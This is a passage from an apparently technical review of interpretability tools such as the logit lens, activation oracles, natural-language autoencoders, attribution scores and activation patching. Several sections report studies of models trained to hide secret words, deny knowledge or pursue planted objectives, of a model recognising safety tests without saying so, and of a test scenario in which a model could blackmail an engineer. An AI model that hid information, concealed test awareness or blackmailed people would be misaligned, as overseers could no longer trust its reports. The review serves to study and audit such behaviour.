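Researchers freeze the model and train the matrix $A_\ell$ and the vector $b_\ell$ on ordinary text to bring $q_\ell$ as close as possible to the model's final distribution. If layer 10 stores a prediction in a rotated or shifted form, $A_{10}$ and $b_{10}$ can undo the rotation or shift, so readings from early layers make more sense.

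But training also changes what the lens measures. The tuned lens gives the best prediction of the final output that this kind of correction can make from $h_\ell$. It is therefore a probe with the model's own outputs as labels, and like any probe it can exploit correlations. If the vector at layer 6 already encodes that the text is about Tokyo and money, the correction can learn to favour "yen" there, even if the model only retrieves the answer at layer 20. It may also hide the intermediate step, because it is trained to turn "Japan" into "yen". The tuned lens is therefore better for finding how early the output becomes predictable, while the plain lens may be better for spotting intermediate steps.

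### Lens readings compared with interventions

Bhalla and colleagues tested whether people can use the lens to steer a model's output. They turned an activation into one score per token in the vocabulary, set the score of a chosen word (such as "yoga" or "coffee") to a multiple of the highest score, and converted the scores back into an activation. Across four models of up to 8 billion parameters, the edited model used the chosen word about 50% of the time with the logit lens and 60% with the tuned lens, at edit strengths that kept the text roughly as coherent as usual. Edits with sparse autoencoders did worse, and asking for the topic in the prompt did better.

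The residual stream carries an edit forward unless a later layer cancels it, so adding the lens direction for "yoga" at layer 18 raises the final logit for "yoga" even if no later layer uses that direction. This experiment therefore shows that lens directions can change the output, but not that a token in a lens reading took part in the computation.

Bersia and Gaintseva compared the logit lens with an intervention on the same network, a copy of Qwen3-8B that fine-tuning had made worse at naming one word. At each layer, they measured how much lower the lens ranked the word than in a comparison model. The gap was small in early layers, widened around the middle and grew sharply towards the end. They then switched off the fine-tuning's weight changes in one block of layers at a time. Switching them off in layers 18 to 23 restored the word best, while doing so in the last layers didn't reliably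 restore it. The lens had shown where the suppression became visible in the vocabulary, several layers after the changes that mattered most, so most people using the lens alone would have looked for the cause in the last layers.

Researchers also test the lens on model organisms, which are models trained to show a known behaviour. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, studied 19 versions of a small model with harmless planted quirks. The lens revealed the quirk more clearly in versions that had kept more of the original model's general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76). They also retrained 80 organisms from another collection by a gentler method, and the lens improved most where general ability had recovered most. Both results are correlational, but they suggest that tests on crudely fine-tuned models may understate how well the lens works on realistic ones.

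### Activation oracles

An activation oracle answers questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, build one by fine-tuning a copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains a layer number, a row of placeholder tokens and a question, such as whether a text has positive sentiment. After the copy's second layer, they add one activation $v_i$ from the original model to the residual stream $h_i$ at each placeholder, scaled to the same length:

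$$h_i' = h_i+\lVert h_i\rVert\,\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}.$$

The oracle then writes its answer like any other language model. Its training set has about a million examples of three kinds. Some ask about the hidden instructions behind a conversation, such as the tone the assistant must adopt. Others are yes/no questions from seven classification datasets. The rest ask for up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the ones whose activations the oracle received. The correct answers come from the text, so researchers can only train the oracle on questions that the text answers.

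The tests were harder because the answer wasn't in the text. In one, versions of Gemma-2-9B gave hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method that reads internals, which was based on the logit lens. On a model that secretly followed an encoded instruction, the oracle scored 59%, against 52%. The oracle also beat earlier internal methods at finding the user's gender in models that denied knowing it. In a fourth test, identifying what kind of bad advice a model had learned to give, it tied with an existing method. On one of the three secret-keeping tasks, a simple prompting trick beat the oracle.

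An oracle's answer depends on the activation, the question and the oracle's own knowledge. Suppose an activation encodes only the words of a request for bomb-making instructions. If someone asks whether the model under study recognises the request as harmful, the oracle can recover the topic, apply its own knowledge of bombs and answer yes, even if that model never computed anything about harm.

To check for this, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models on facts about 100 invented people and gave them prompts containing only a name. They then asked an oracle trained on the original model for details such as the person's favourite food. Neither the prompt nor the oracle's weights contained the invented facts, so the oracle could beat guessing only by reading them from the activations. Oracles for the open-weight models got about 14% right, compared with 5% for an untrained copy, and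 one for Claude Haiku 3.5 got 35%. The oracles therefore read some of the stored knowledge but were wrong most of the time. Their training did not teach them to express uncertainty. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) has since explored drawing several answers and using their agreement as a measure of confidence.

### Natural-language autoencoders

A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation without receiving a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed the method at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They use two copies of the model under study. The verbaliser turns an activation $h$ into a few paragraphs of text $z$, and the reconstructor turns the text back into a vector $\hat h(z)$. Training minimises

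$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h(z)\rVert^2.$$

Without preparation, the verbaliser would produce gibberish, so Claude first reads text snippets and guesses what a model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. Both copies are then fine-tuned on these guesses. During the reinforcement learning that follows, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation and gets more reward for those that let the reconstructor reproduce the activation more closely. The share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction explains rises from 0.3–0.4 after fine-tuning to 0.6–0.8 after reinforcement learning.

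The lack of a question is an advantage because an activation reader can build a false answer around a question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also trained oracles and found that rewording a question changed their scores by up to ten percentage points. When asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, one of those oracles confidently made up a rationale about memorable brand names.

Researchers can use the autoencoder to look for signs that a model recognises a safety test without mentioning it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied it to 50 random tokens from each of Claude Opus 4.6's responses and counted a response if any description referred to being tested. The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model's written output never mentioned a test. Two of 50 ordinary coding sessions were also counted, and both were about designing evaluations.

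Nobody can check such a reading against the model's actual state, so the researchers changed things that should affect the reading. Steering the model towards or away from representing a test moved the rate in the expected direction. More realistic prompts lowered the rate or left it the same on all eleven evaluations they edited. This is good evidence that the readings track something related to recognising a test, but it doesn't show that they are calibrated, so a rate of 20% on one evaluation means little except in comparison with the rate on another.

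Descriptions of a model's activations can also contain information that the model can't report when asked. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B for the age group of bloggers, the period of old books and the native language of essay writers. For almost every wording of the question, it was more accurate when it read the autoencoder's descriptions of its own activations than when it read the texts. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the texts alone, so the autoencoder may add little on questions like these when a stronger model is available.

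### Good reconstruction doesn't require true descriptions

Many of the claims in these descriptions are false. The Alignment Forum post *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that, for Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about a text's theme were accurate, compared with 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about details. One description of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put more trust in claims that recur across neighbouring tokens, which are more often true.

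The post also reports tests of how much the warm start matters, using Qwen2.5-7B. When Claude's guesses all ended with the sentence that Carthage must be destroyed, reinforcement learning removed that sentence within 100 steps, because a constant sentence carries no information about the activation. But when Claude deliberately wrote untrue statements about each text, 99.3% of the finished autoencoder's claims were untrue, and it still explained 68% of the variance, against 70% for the normal one. The normal version's accurate claims also fell during reinforcement learning, from 21% to 7.6%.

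One likely reason is that even the false descriptions quoted the last token correctly, and that token matters a lot for reconstruction. An autoencoder warm-started on only the final paragraph of each guess, which describes the end of the text, still explained 67% of the variance. False statements may also vary with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor can learn. If "this is about Portuguese fishing" reliably accompanies activations from texts about Latin American textiles, the reconstructor can use that statement to help reconstruct them.

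Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this on one released autoencoder by using its reconstructor to turn pairs of descriptions into vectors and checking which vector was closer to the real activation. The verbaliser's own description was closer than descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one claim made false, the original was closer in only 60.2% of 35 comparisons, about one and a half standard errors above chance. Rewriting the description without changing its meaning made little difference, so the verbaliser and reconstructor don't seem to have developed a private code.

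Changes to the training help somewhat. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) trains the verbaliser against the whole range of activations that fit a description instead of the standard single reconstructed vector, which slows the growth of false claims. Bazzani and Mossing added a short final phase that rewards true claims and penalises false ones. This made the claims substantially more accurate, but applying it throughout training made the descriptions vague. The reward also covers only claims that a judge can check against the input text, so it excludes claims about the model's own processing, which auditors care about most.

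### Oracles that learn not to report a concept

In July 2026, Bersia and Gaintseva reported that training an oracle on a fine-tuned model's own activations can backfire when investigating whether the model is hiding something. They trained versions of Qwen3-8B to hold one of five secret words (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book) without saying it. They then trained one oracle on each version and one on the original model.

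On versions trained only to give helpful hints, the oracle trained on the original model named the secret word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a version with a different secret did so 71% of the time, and oracles trained on a version with the same secret only 35%. The oracle trained on the "leaf" model was specifically bad at reporting "leaf". On a model with two secrets, "leaf" and "moon", it gave "moon" a much higher probability than "leaf".

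A linear probe on the oracle's own activations could still identify the word well above chance, even though the oracle didn't output it. A plausible explanation is that "leaf" was present in all of the oracle's training activations but never helped it answer a training question, so it learned to ignore the word. On models trained to refuse any request for the secret, all the oracles did worse and differed less from one another. The study covers one base model and five words, and nobody knows how often the problem occurs in real audits.

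### Hypotheses, causes and absences

These readers are most useful when a researcher has no hypothesis yet. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions of the model's activations referred to Russian well before the model wrote any, and often before anything in the prompt suggested it. They guessed that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated reply, searched the data and found such examples. The descriptions could have been false, but the researchers confirmed their guess by checking the data directly. Descriptions also helped AI agents uncover a model's planted objective without access to its training data.

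The readers do much worse on questions about cause. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected odd behaviours from real use and tested what caused them by editing the prompts. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies. When they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it misstated the range in 1 of 30. They also asked another model to predict, from the transcript, which edits would change the behaviour. Access to an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder didn't improve its predictions. The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

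Bazzani and Mossing saw something similar when they used descriptions to judge whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Accuracy stopped improving after the first 100 training steps. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint.

A description can still help researchers choose what to change in a causal test, though the evidence for a cause comes from the intervention. When Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet, the descriptions of its activations at the end of the first line mentioned "rabbit" as the coming rhyme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit words to mouse words, used the reconstructor to turn both texts into vectors, and added the difference between the vectors to the model's activation. When the added difference was large enough, the "rabbit" endings disappeared and the model rhymed with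 "mouse" or "house", though only about half of the attempts succeeded.

If an activation reader's descriptions don't mention a concept, that is poor evidence that the concept is absent. In a test where Opus 4.6 could blackmail an engineer, the model sometimes wrote that the scenario looked artificial, but the reader's descriptions showed this suspicion in fewer responses than the model's written text did. Even the descriptions of tokens next to those remarks didn't mention it. The layer also matters. An autoencoder trained just before the middle of one model detected a planted concept that another, trained two-thirds of the way through, missed. Before treating a missing concept as absent, a researcher can add a known concept to the activations at several strengths and see when the descriptions start to mention it. Bazzani and Mossing did this with 58 concepts, and their standard autoencoder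 detected them more reliably from layers 12 and 18 than from layer 24, the layer it was trained on.

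## What attribution scores can show

Attribution methods address questions about causes more directly than the activation readers in the previous section, which did badly on them. They score each part of an input, or each component of the network, by how much it contributed to one output. A developer might use them to find which words in a harmless prompt made a chat model refuse. Two methods may give the same word scores of 0 and 0.5 and both be correct, because they measure different things.

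### Four scores for the same input

Let $f(x)$ be the output to explain, such as the logit of a refusal, and let $x_1,\dots,x_p$ be the inputs. The simplest score is the gradient, $\partial f/\partial x_i$, the rate at which the output changes as $x_i$ changes. Another score, gradient times input, is $x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$. In a language model, the inputs are the entries of the token embeddings, and a token's score is the sum of these products over the entries of its embedding.

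Two other methods compare the input with a baseline $x'$ that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f(x'+\alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

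Shapley values come from game theory, and Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the popular SHAP framework on them. If $v(S)$ is the output when only the inputs in the set $S$ are present, the Shapley value of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,[\,v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\,].$$

This is the average change in output when input $i$ arrives, over all the orders in which the inputs could arrive one by one.

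Suppose a model refuses if a prompt contains either of two alarming phrases. Let $x_1$ be 1 if the first phrase is present and 0 if it is absent, define $x_2$ the same way for the second phrase, and let the refusal score be $f=\min(x_1+x_2,1)$. The prompt contains both phrases, so $x=(1,1)$, and the baseline is $(0,0)$.

At $(1,1)$ the sum is 2, which is above the cap, so small changes have no effect. Both gradients are therefore 0, and so is gradient times input. Removing either phrase alone leaves the score at 1. Integrated gradients follows the line from the baseline to $(1,1)$, where $f=\min(2\alpha,1)$. Each input has a gradient of 1 until $\alpha=0.5$ and 0 after that, so each phrase gets 0.5. For the Shapley value, the phrase added first raises the score from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each phrase gets 0.5 when averaged over the two orders.

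Two other functions show what the 0.5 leaves out:

| Refusal score | Gradient | Drop when one phrase is removed | Integrated gradients | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\min(x_1+x_2,1)$: either phrase is enough | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $(x_1+x_2)/2$: each phrase adds half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x_1x_2$: both phrases are needed | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The gradient gives the effect of a very small change. Gradient times input extends that slope to zero, so it matches the effect of removing an input only if the function is linear between the input's value and zero. Removal gives the effect of deleting one phrase while the other stays. Integrated gradients and Shapley values divide the total difference $f(x)-f(x')$ among the inputs, a property called completeness. In all three rows that difference is 1 and the two phrases play identical roles, so each gets 0.5. A developer can't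 tell from the 0.5 whether deleting one phrase will stop the refusal.

The two ways of dividing the total can also disagree. For $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at $(1,3)$ with a baseline of $(0,0)$, integrated gradients assigns the full 1 to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller value all along the line from the baseline. Shapley values assign 0.5 to each input, because the output rises only once both inputs have changed from their baseline values. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example, call the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective". They had hoped to single out one method by listing properties that any attribution should have, but other researchers found counterexamples to their uniqueness claims. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, supplied corrected proofs. Even a correct uniqueness proof only shows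 which formula follows from the listed properties, and the user still has to decide whether those properties suit the question.

The choice of baseline also affects the scores. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives every black pixel a score of exactly 0, since $x_i-x'_i=0$, even if the model relies on that pixel being black. The choice of output matters as well. The model may give the word "I" a high score at the start of a refusal only because "I" is grammatical there. Ferrando and colleagues describe a contrastive version that explains the difference between two tokens' scores, which comes closer to explaining why the model refused instead of complying.

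### Tests on networks with random weights

Attribution maps for images often look convincing because they trace the object in the picture. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top down, and compared the map at each stage with the original. A method that explains the trained network should produce a very different map once the weights are random. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels.

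Plain gradients and GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer, passed the randomization test. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, failed because its maps hardly changed however many layers were randomized. An edge detector, which uses no network, produced similar pictures.

For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on the measure. The outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had random weights, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But the signs changed, and the rank correlation of the signed scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Both methods multiply by the input, so the image remains visible in the map whatever the gradient is. Joshi and colleagues cite this paper for the claim that saliency maps remain stable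 under randomisation, which is true of guided backpropagation but not of plain gradients.

The failures also depend partly on the task. If an image contains a single object on an empty background, a map from almost any network will highlight the object. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation also passed on that task. Passing shows only that a map depends on the weights, and the map can still be wrong about which inputs matter.

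### An impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of what the table above shows. The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Here "linear" means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per input, each input's score depends only on its own function.

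Suppose a user wants to know whether the output rises or falls as one input increases near the current example. The user sees the attribution scores and applies any decision rule to them. Let specificity be the rule's worst-case chance of being right among models of the first kind, and sensitivity its worst-case chance among models of the second kind. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity},$$

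and a user who ignores the model and flips a coin does equally well.

The theorem assumes that the input can vary around its current value and that part of the baseline lies outside the range the question is about. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with piecewise linear behaviour outside it, as neural networks of reasonable size can. A complete and linear score depends on the model's behaviour far from the example, so Bilodeau and colleagues can fix any behaviour nearby and adjust the model elsewhere to produce any score they choose. They then build two models with identical scores, one that rises near the example and one that falls.

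This is a worst-case result, so it might not hold for trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether attribution methods could show which way a feature should move to raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. Gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did better than guessing on images.

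Several things escape the theorem. If the model is linear, all these methods recover its behaviour. For a small enough change, the gradient gives the right answer, because it ignores everything far away. The user can also run the model on changed inputs. To detect whether a 5% change in a feature can move the output by more than 1%, in a model whose output never changes faster than its input, $n$ random queries succeed with probability

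$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n,$$

where $\varepsilon=0.01$, $\delta=0.05$ and $L=1$ is the limit on the slope. Five queries are enough for 92%. Searching over ten features at once takes about 20,000, because the number grows exponentially with the number of features.

### Is attribution associational?

Occlusion, gradients and integrated gradients all describe how a model responds when someone sets its input, so as claims about the model they are interventional. Occlusion deletes or masks a word and runs the model again. A gradient is the limit of such changes as they become very small, and integrated gradients adds up many gradients. Joshi and colleagues put feature attribution on the lowest rung of the causal ladder because nobody intervenes on the process that generated the data. But their own list of interventional questions includes changing a prompt and seeing how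 the output changes, which is what occlusion does.

Attribution scores are not reliable as claims about the world. Suppose a sensor reading $x_1$ contains a signal plus electrical hum, and a second sensor $x_2$ measures only the hum. The best predictor of the signal is $x_1-x_2$, so attribution gives $x_2$ a large score although the hum is unrelated to the signal. *Explainable AI needs formalization* counts this as a failure and shows that it affects most popular methods. The score correctly describes the model, whose output changes with $x_2$, but it would be a mistake to conclude that $x_2$ is associated with the signal.

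Shapley values can be associational or interventional, depending on how the calculation drops an input. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues that dropping an input should be an intervention. Suppose a model computes $f=x_1$, and in the data $x_2$ is always an exact copy of $x_1$, each being 0 or 1 equally often. The associational calculation drops $x_1$ by averaging over the cases that match the observed $x_2=1$. Because $x_1$ is also 1 in all of those cases, both inputs get a Shapley value of 0.25 at $(1,1)$. The interventional calculation instead draws $x_1$ independently of $x_2$. This gives $x_1$ a value of 0.5 and $x_2$ a value of 0, which is right for a model that doesn't use $x_2$.

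Correlated inputs also make attribution a poor guide to the data. If two inputs carry the same information, two equally accurate models can rely on different ones. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such inputs can be complete, faithful to each model and stable across models. *Signal or noise?* found a correlation of only 0.52 between attribution maps from ECG classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Some of that disagreement may come from real differences between the networks, but doctors should still be cautious about using one such map to learn about the heart.

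### Attribution patching

Researchers also score attention heads, MLPs and other components inside the network. The exact way is activation patching, which needs a separate run for each component. Let $a$ be a component's activation on one prompt, $a'$ its activation on a contrasting prompt, and $M$ the output score. Patching measures $\Delta$, and attribution patching estimates it from the gradient:

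$$\Delta=M(a')-M(a),\qquad \hat\Delta=(a'-a)\cdot\nabla_a M(a).$$

One backward pass gives the gradients for every component, so thousands of estimates cost about as much as a few ordinary runs.

The estimate is exact if the output is linear in the activation. Otherwise, it can be too small or too large. Suppose the output is $M=\min(a,1)$, where $a$ is the activation. Patching $a$ from 2 to 0 lowers the output by 1, but the gradient at 2 is 0, so the estimate is 0. Patching from 0 to 2 raises the output by 1, but the gradient at 0 is 1, so the estimate is 2.

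Both errors occur in practice. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found only a weak match between estimated and exact effects ($R^2=0.27$), with the estimates about twice the size of the exact effects. The estimates were still better than an older search method at finding circuits, so a rough ranking can be useful even when the numbers are inaccurate. *AtP* (2024) studied important components that the estimate misses. One cause is attention concentrated almost entirely on one token, which makes the gradient nearly zero. Recomputing the attention weights exactly, and using gradients only after that step, fixes this. The paper also recommends patching random groups of the low-scoring components to bound the size of any missed effect.

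Much of the error comes from later parts of the network. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write $\delta=a'-a$ and expand the error as

$$\Delta-\hat\Delta=\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta+\text{smaller terms},$$

where $H$ holds the second derivatives of $M$ and so captures how the whole downstream network bends. Earlier corrections used only the curvature of the component itself, which turned out to be almost uncorrelated with the curvature that matters. Correcting with it was worse than making no correction. Zhang and Wang instead compute the first error term directly and divide it by the estimate to get a reliability score. When the score is near 1, the error may be as large as the estimate. Researchers can then correct only the doubtful components, and on Llama-3.1-8B a version that takes the correction in five steps cut the error by up to 82%. *Correcting Attribution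 Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) takes another route, patching a few components exactly and using the errors found there to adjust the other estimates.

The approximation's accuracy varies by model, so it needs to be checked on each one. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared exact and estimated effects in models that control robots. For one of these models, π0.5, the correlation between the two was 0.089, indistinguishable from zero. For one type of change to the instructions, the estimated effect was the largest positive one of all, but exact patching gave a negative effect.

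A common remedy for flat gradients is to borrow from integrated gradients. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) introduced EAP-IG, which replaces the single gradient with an average over $m$ blends of the two prompts' embeddings, $z$ and $z'$. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) writes the score for a component as

$$\hat\Delta_{\mathrm{IG}}=(a'-a)\cdot\frac1m\sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\nabla_a M\!\left(z'+\tfrac{k}{m}(z-z')\right).$$

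Researchers can measure how far the whole output distribution moves from the original one. Plain attribution patching fails with this measure because the distance has its minimum of zero at the original prompt, so the gradient there is zero for every component.

But averaging also changes what the score measures. In the earlier example, two heads can each trigger refusal alone, and the refusal score is $\min(a_1+a_2,1)$. If both activations fall steadily from 1 to 0 as one prompt blends into the other, ordinary attribution patching correctly estimates that patching either head alone has an effect of 0, while EAP-IG gives each head −0.5. The EAP-IG score is useful for finding backup heads, but it is wrong as an estimate of single-head patching. Both methods also need a contrasting prompt that lines up with the original token by token. *Beyond Patching* (2026) treats this as a limitation, since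 many behaviours have no natural prompt of that kind.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is meant to show the steps between prompt and output as well as the parts that matter. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They start by building a replacement model, in which a cross-layer transcoder replaces the MLPs. A transcoder is a network trained to reproduce MLP outputs from a small number of active features, and "cross-layer" means that each feature can contribute to the MLP outputs of its own layer and all later ones. On test prompts chosen to exclude easy ones, the best replacement for an 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original 50% of the time.

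That is too inaccurate to explain a particular output, so for each prompt they build a local replacement model. They record the original model's attention patterns and normalisation factors on that prompt and hold them fixed. They also add back the difference between each MLP's actual output and the transcoder's reconstruction of it, and these differences appear in the graph as error nodes. The local model then gives exactly the same output as the original, but only because the differences were added back, so the match is not evidence that the two models work the same way.

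With attention and normalisation fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is linear. If feature $s$ has activation $a_s$, its edge to feature $t$ is $A_{s\to t}=a_s w_{s\to t}$, where $w_{s\to t}$ adds up all the direct routes between them. The input to $t$, before its activation threshold, is the sum of its incoming edges. Each edge is gradient times input, and because the slope is constant, the attribution is exact for the local model. The graph can have millions of edges, and the researchers prune it to about a tenth of its nodes, which loses about 20% of the behaviour it explains.

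In one example, a model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The attribution graph has a path from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote its first letter, and these feed features for "DAG". The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it matters mainly by directing attention, which the graph can't show because it treats attention as fixed. The graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why the attention heads moved it. If a jailbreak works by drawing attention away from a harmful phrase, the graph will omit the most important step.

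Error nodes hide other steps because they have no incoming edges to show what produced them. Two scores measure how much is hidden. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that runs from the prompt through features, and the completeness score is the share of direct inputs to the graph's nodes that doesn't come from errors. *Cross-Layer TopK* (November 2026) compared several transcoders on 100 prompts. The best reached 0.902 for completeness but only 0.617 for replacement, so over a third of the influence on the output began in error nodes. The error at each step is small, but errors add up along paths through many layers. Neither score tests whether the remaining features play the same role in the original model.

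Testing this requires interventions on the original model. To check the path from "Analytics", a researcher suppresses its features in that model and sees whether the later features and the "DAG" output weaken as the graph predicts. Ameisen and colleagues report that the effects in such experiments were generally in the direction their graphs predicted, with some deviations. The open-source tool *circuit-tracer* lets others run the same kind of test. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations.

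Researchers also have to test their interpretation of the graph. Even a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes, which they group and name. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) relies on human experts for this step, while *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) automates much of the grouping. Suppressing a group labelled "recognises a harmful request" can show that the group affects refusal, but the label needs separate tests, for example with harmless prompts that contain alarming words.

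## What patching, ablation and steering can show

Researchers can test attribution scores by changing activations and running the model again. They can copy in an activation from another prompt (activation patching), remove a component's contribution (ablation) or add a chosen direction (steering). All three measure how an edit changes the output, but people can draw the wrong conclusions from this about the unedited model. For example, they may conclude that a component plays no part because removing it changed nothing, or that a direction is what normally causes refusal because adding it can cause refusal.

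### Activation patching step by step

Patching usually starts with two prompts that differ in one respect. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, use "The Eiffel Tower is in" as the clean prompt, with the answer "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in" as the corrupted prompt, with the answer "Rome". The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
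2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with its clean value and let the later layers compute as usual.
4. Score each run with the same metric, such as the logit difference $\mathrm{LD}=\mathrm{logit}(\text{Paris})-\mathrm{logit}(\text{Rome})$.
5. Normalise the result:

$$\text{effect}=\frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}}-\mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}}-\mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

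If the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 1.2 in the patched run, the patch recovers 4.2 of the 7-point gap, an effect of 0.6. An effect of 0 means the patch left the logit difference unchanged, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result. A component that works against the right answer has a negative effect.

Patching only detects components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that swapping the Colosseum for the Louvre traces how the model handles the landmark, while translating the prompt into Italian traces how it handles the language. If the prompts are "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", patching won't find a component that identifies the answer as a country, because that component does the same thing on both prompts.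 Likewise, in a study of refusal, pairing a harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic would give different results than pairing it with a trivia question.

### Noising and denoising

Researchers call the procedure above denoising, because it puts clean values into a corrupted run. Noising does the reverse, putting corrupted values into a clean run to see what breaks. The two can give opposite results for the same component.

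Suppose components A and B feed into a third component, C, and the model refuses when C is 1. A and B are both 1 on the clean prompt, a harmful request, and both 0 on the corrupted prompt, a harmless one.

| Run | A | B | C = A AND B | C = A OR B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean, A noised | 0 | 1 | 0 (refusal breaks) | 1 (no change) |
| Corrupted, A denoised | 1 | 0 | 0 (no change) | 1 (refusal returns) |
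| Clean, A and B noised | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted, A and B denoised | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Heimersheim and Nanda use this example to argue for running both experiments. Denoising A and B one at a time misses both in the AND circuit, and noising them one at a time misses both in the OR circuit. In the AND circuit, denoising A alone changes nothing, even though A holds half of the relevant information. This contradicts *PatchLens* (2026), a teaching tool for non-experts, which states that if a denoising patch leaves the output unchanged, the relevant information was encoded elsewhere.

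The order of components also affects what patching finds. In another of Heimersheim and Nanda's examples, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, noising the head, the neuron or either word's embedding breaks the completion. Denoising restores it only when applied to the neuron, because the neuron's clean value already reflects everything computed before it. Noising therefore finds every part of this circuit, while denoising finds a point that all the needed information passes through.

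Path patching separates the routes between components by sending the replaced value to only one chosen later component, while the rest of the network receives the original value. Suppose that in one network, component A affects the output only through component B. In another, A affects the output directly, and B reads A and amplifies its effect. Ordinary patching of A and B can give the same results in both networks, but patching only the direct path from A to the output has an effect only in the second.

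### Can patching show that a component is necessary?

Joshi and colleagues write that patching identifies a sufficient "control handle" but not a necessary one, and that showing necessity requires counterfactual evidence. This is true of denoising. In the OR circuit, denoising A restores refusal, but denoising B would have restored it too.

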